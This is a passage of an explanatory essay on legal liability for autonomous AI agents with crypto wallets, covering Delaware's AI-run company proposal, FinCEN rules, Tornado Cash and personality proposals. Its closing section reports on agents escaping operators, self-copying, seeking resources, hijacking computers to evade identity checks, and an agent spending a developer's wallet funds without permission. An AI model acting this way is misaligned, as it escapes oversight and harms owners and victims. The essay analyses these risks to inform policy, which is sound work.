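For an agent with an operator, a law like Ohio's mostly confirms existing law, since Air Canada lost its case without such a statute. Its ban on AI in leadership positions would change more, because it conflicts with Wyoming's law, which lets software manage a company. If nobody can find the operator, a rule that the AI cannot bear liability leaves the victim with nobody to sue. Wu (2026) makes the same distinction in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent, but responsibility for agents that anonymous developers launch on decentralised infrastructure remains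 unresolved.

### Delaware's AI-run company

Delaware is considering the opposite approach. In July 2026, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced in *Fortune* a plan for an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which turns laws and regulations into software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Under the plan, an agent would get its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*).

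WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* sets out the main rules of the draft:

- The AIC has a single member, a person or an entity, who must keep it adequately capitalised.
- The agent runs daily operations and keeps a log of what it does.
- The member is not liable for the company's debts, unless the member left it short of capital or used it to break the law or commit fraud.
- The company may have any lawful purpose except banking.
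- Organisations have 30 months to apply to join a supervised trial, which a committee and an administrator would oversee.

The AIC therefore has an owner. But its member may be an entity, and if that entity were one of Bayern's memberless companies, no person would own the AIC even indirectly. The committee could refuse such an application, though Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, complains that Delaware has given little detail on whom it would admit.

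Bruner also sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported in November that the plan was still only a proposal. Lawmakers are expected to take it up in January 2027.

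### User or money transmitter?

An agent with its own wallet raises a further question, which is whether it needs to register as a financial business. The US rules come from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. FinCEN (2013) divided the people who deal in virtual currency into three groups:

- **Users** obtain virtual currency to buy goods or services. They do not have to register, file reports or keep the records that financial businesses must keep.
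- **Exchangers** are in business to swap virtual currency for ordinary money, other funds or other virtual currency.
- **Administrators** are in business to issue a virtual currency and have the authority to withdraw it from circulation.

An exchanger or administrator that accepts virtual currency and passes it on, or buys and sells it, is a money transmitter unless an exemption applies. Money transmission means accepting money, or a substitute for it, from one person and sending it to another person or place.

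The drawing agent looks like a user while it sells pictures and spends the proceeds on its server. If it starts a service that changes customers' ETH into USDC for a fee, it looks like an exchanger. If Bob sends it $500 to pass on to his landlord, it is transmitting money. An agent that looks for profitable work could start doing either without anyone planning it, and people might not be able to foresee this from its published code, because a language model decides which jobs to take.

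The definitions also begin with the word "person". If Carol directs the agent, she is the user or the transmitter, and the rules apply to her. If nobody directs it, the rules, read literally, apply to no one.

Allen and colleagues add a practical difficulty. Regulators have mostly supervised the points where people change ordinary money into crypto and back, such as exchanges. An agent that earns stablecoins and pays its bills in stablecoins never passes through those points. This is hard to maintain because most suppliers still want dollars, but an agent that rents everything through x402 would come close to operating this way.

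### What Tornado Cash shows about operators

The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. People deposit cryptocurrency in its smart contracts and later withdraw it to a different address, using a cryptographic proof that does not reveal which deposit was theirs. Criminals used it to hide stolen money. FinCEN had classified mixers as money transmitters in its 2019 guidance.

The US Treasury first tried to act against the software by putting Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that contracts that nobody could change were not property under the law, so the Treasury had no power to sanction them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

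Prosecutors had more success against the people behind Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial on those charges is to begin on 26 April 2027 and that the judge had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

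According to the government's account in the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), Storm and his partners created the core features of Tornado Cash, paid for its critical infrastructure, promoted it, and took out more than $12 million in profit. Allen and colleagues read the prosecution as resting on this continuing effort to run a service, rather than on having written contracts that nobody can change. They conclude that for agents, the question becomes "who is the operator?"

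Suppose Carol launches an agent that passes on payments for strangers. If she pays for its server, advertises it and takes a share of the fees, her position is much like Storm's. If the agent pays for its own server, writes its own advertising and keeps its fees, the only item left on the government's list is the first, that she created it. An agent that met the break-even condition would therefore also weaken the case against its maker. Carol would be unwise to rely on this, because prosecutors could argue that launching a program she knew would move criminal money was enough, and Storm's conviction may not survive.

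Storm's lawyers have also cited a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. If courts extend that reasoning to crypto, companies that rent servers or sell model access to agents would also have a stronger defence, and victims would have fewer people to sue.

### Duties attached to the money

Qu and colleagues doubt that tracing harm back to people will keep working. As an agent copies itself, adapts and changes its settings over a long period, its behaviour may drift far from what its maker designed. A court would then struggle to connect a particular harm to a human decision.

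Their proposal has three parts:

1. The law gives the agent a limited legal personality, only so that courts have a stable target. Somebody could sue the agent, fine it or get an order against it, and it might have to carry insurance or post a bond. It would not gain human rights.
2. The obligations attach to its assets, so that authorities can freeze or seize its money.
3. People who materially enabled the agent's launch or benefited from it remain liable for what is left, especially if they omitted safeguards that the law required.

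The third part answers the main objection to personality, which Qu and colleagues share. With full personality, somebody could launch an agent to do risky or harmful work, collect the benefits, and leave the agent to take the blame.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the rules. The drawing agent sells a copy of another artist's work, and a court awards the artist $50,000. The agent's wallet holds $2,000. For this example, Delaware's draft requires a further $10,000 of capital, and Qu and colleagues' proposal requires a $10,000 bond. Carol is solvent and has broken no other rule.

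| Rule | From the agent's side | From Carol | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, if the court attributes the act to Carol | $2,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| Full personality and nothing else | $2,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Delaware's draft | $12,000 | $0 | $38,000 |
| Limited personality with continuing liability | $12,000 | $38,000 | $0 |

If Carol is anonymous, nobody can make her pay under any of the rules, so the artist gets only what the authorities can reach on the agent's side. A bond protects the artist best in this case, because a third party holds it from the start.

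Seizing the wallet is harder than the proposal suggests. An agent trying to avoid seizure would hold ETH, which no company can freeze, and if the key exists only inside a sealed processor, nobody can obey an order to hand it over.

Insurance and bonds would also make it harder for an agent that complies with the law to keep running. If a policy cost the drawing agent $3 a day, its daily running costs would rise from $10.60 to $13.60, an expense that an agent operating illegally would avoid. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that liability will not deter everyone, since people who launch agents as experiments, on principle or out of malice may not care about legal risk.

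### The case for full personality

D'Souza, whose company Boardy works on AI, argues from accountability. An agent acts for somebody else, the principal, who is held responsible if something goes wrong. AI has created billions of agents and, in D'Souza's words, "not one new principal". When anybody can fake or mass-produce messages, designs and offers, people trust them less and do less business. D'Souza therefore wants AI that can take responsibility for itself.

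The diagnosis is reasonable, but it does not show that the AI needs to be the principal. The Air Canada passenger trusted the chatbot because the airline's name was on the website, and the airline had money and a reputation to lose. Air Canada served well enough as the principal once the tribunal held it responsible. A program could build up savings and a good reputation of its own, as Botto has to some extent, but it could also abandon both and start again with a new wallet. Allen and colleagues point out that blockchain identities make it hard to attach a bad reputation to whoever earned it, and that a reputation suffers only after the harm is done.

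President Javier Milei of Argentina argues that companies owned by AI would help the economy grow. Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* describes his plan for a "non-human corporation" that AI would also operate. The corporation could have human shareholders but would not need any. It would pay low taxes, write its own governance rules and operate without regulation. Milei compares it with the limited liability company, which he traces to the Dutch East India Company and credits with unleashing capitalism.

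Limited liability helped capitalism because it encouraged people to invest. A company with no human shareholders has no investors to encourage. It could still be useful if it did valuable work that nobody wanted to own, but someone usually wants to own profitable work. The exemption from regulation is a separate matter, because ordinary companies have legal personality and are still regulated.

Supporters have a better reply to the objection about shields, which is that makers already have one. Carol can form an ordinary LLC for the drawing agent today. Meow sells this arrangement, arguing that a hijacked agent can then lose no more than its own company's balance. A registered AIC with a log and a capital requirement might leave victims better off than an ordinary LLC would. This reply works for agents with a known human member, but it does not justify removing the human, because a court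 can disregard an LLC that its owner has abused only if there is an owner to pursue.

Legal personality would also force courts to decide which program is the person. If the drawing agent makes ten copies and one of them defrauds Bob, he might have a claim against that copy, all ten, or the original. Companies avoid this problem because a register lists each one separately. A trustee or a foundation like the Truth Collective also avoids it, because the trustee or foundation appears in court instead of the agent.

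### Agents that nobody can stop

Suing somebody is of little use if the agent keeps running. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might launch one deliberately, perhaps to do harm, or an ordinary agent might escape its operator's environment and copy itself.

They give several reasons to take this seriously. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of task leading agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited unknown security flaws by itself. Training rewards capture people's intentions imperfectly, so an agent launched for a harmless purpose might do damage. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so an agent may seek both without being asked. In October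 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a research agent had found a developer's wallet through a publicly known recovery phrase and spent the worthless test currency in it without permission, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*.

There is less evidence that such an agent could survive. In the copying experiments that Allen and colleagues cite, the models could not complete every step of moving to outside computers, though newer models may. Nearly all the Spore.fun agents died out when traders lost interest. The six agents in the Japanese trial did not try to escape their controls. Money is a serious limit for an agent that stays within the law. A hundred copies of the drawing agent would cost $1,060 a day to run, and Sami earned 63 cents.

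That limit does not apply to an agent that can break into computers instead of renting them. Using stolen machines would also let an agent avoid the identity checks that stopped the models in the copying experiments. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to earn more may drift into spam or fraud, where the returns can be higher. They suggest that alignment training can make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

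Such an agent would resemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Qu and colleagues use botnets as an example of something rare that did lasting damage. But police and companies have taken down many botnets, usually by seizing the servers that send them orders. An agent whose copies each make their own decisions would have no such server, which is a good reason to worry about it. Its copies would still depend on machines whose owners can clean or unplug them, though. Many people would have to work together to stop the agent, but "unstoppable" is probably too strong a word for it.

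Both groups prefer prevention to punishment. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing, raising the cost of fully automated participation, and checking for a human in sensitive settings. Allen and colleagues suggest capping spending, limiting the rate of transactions, and adding circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

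A cap in an agent's wallet restrains the agent only if its maker installs one. Cloud companies and stablecoin issuers could apply similar limits to everyone, including agents with no known operator. But these limits would also slow down legitimate customers, many of whom now use agents themselves, and the companies would have to decide whom to cut off without a court ruling on who was responsible.
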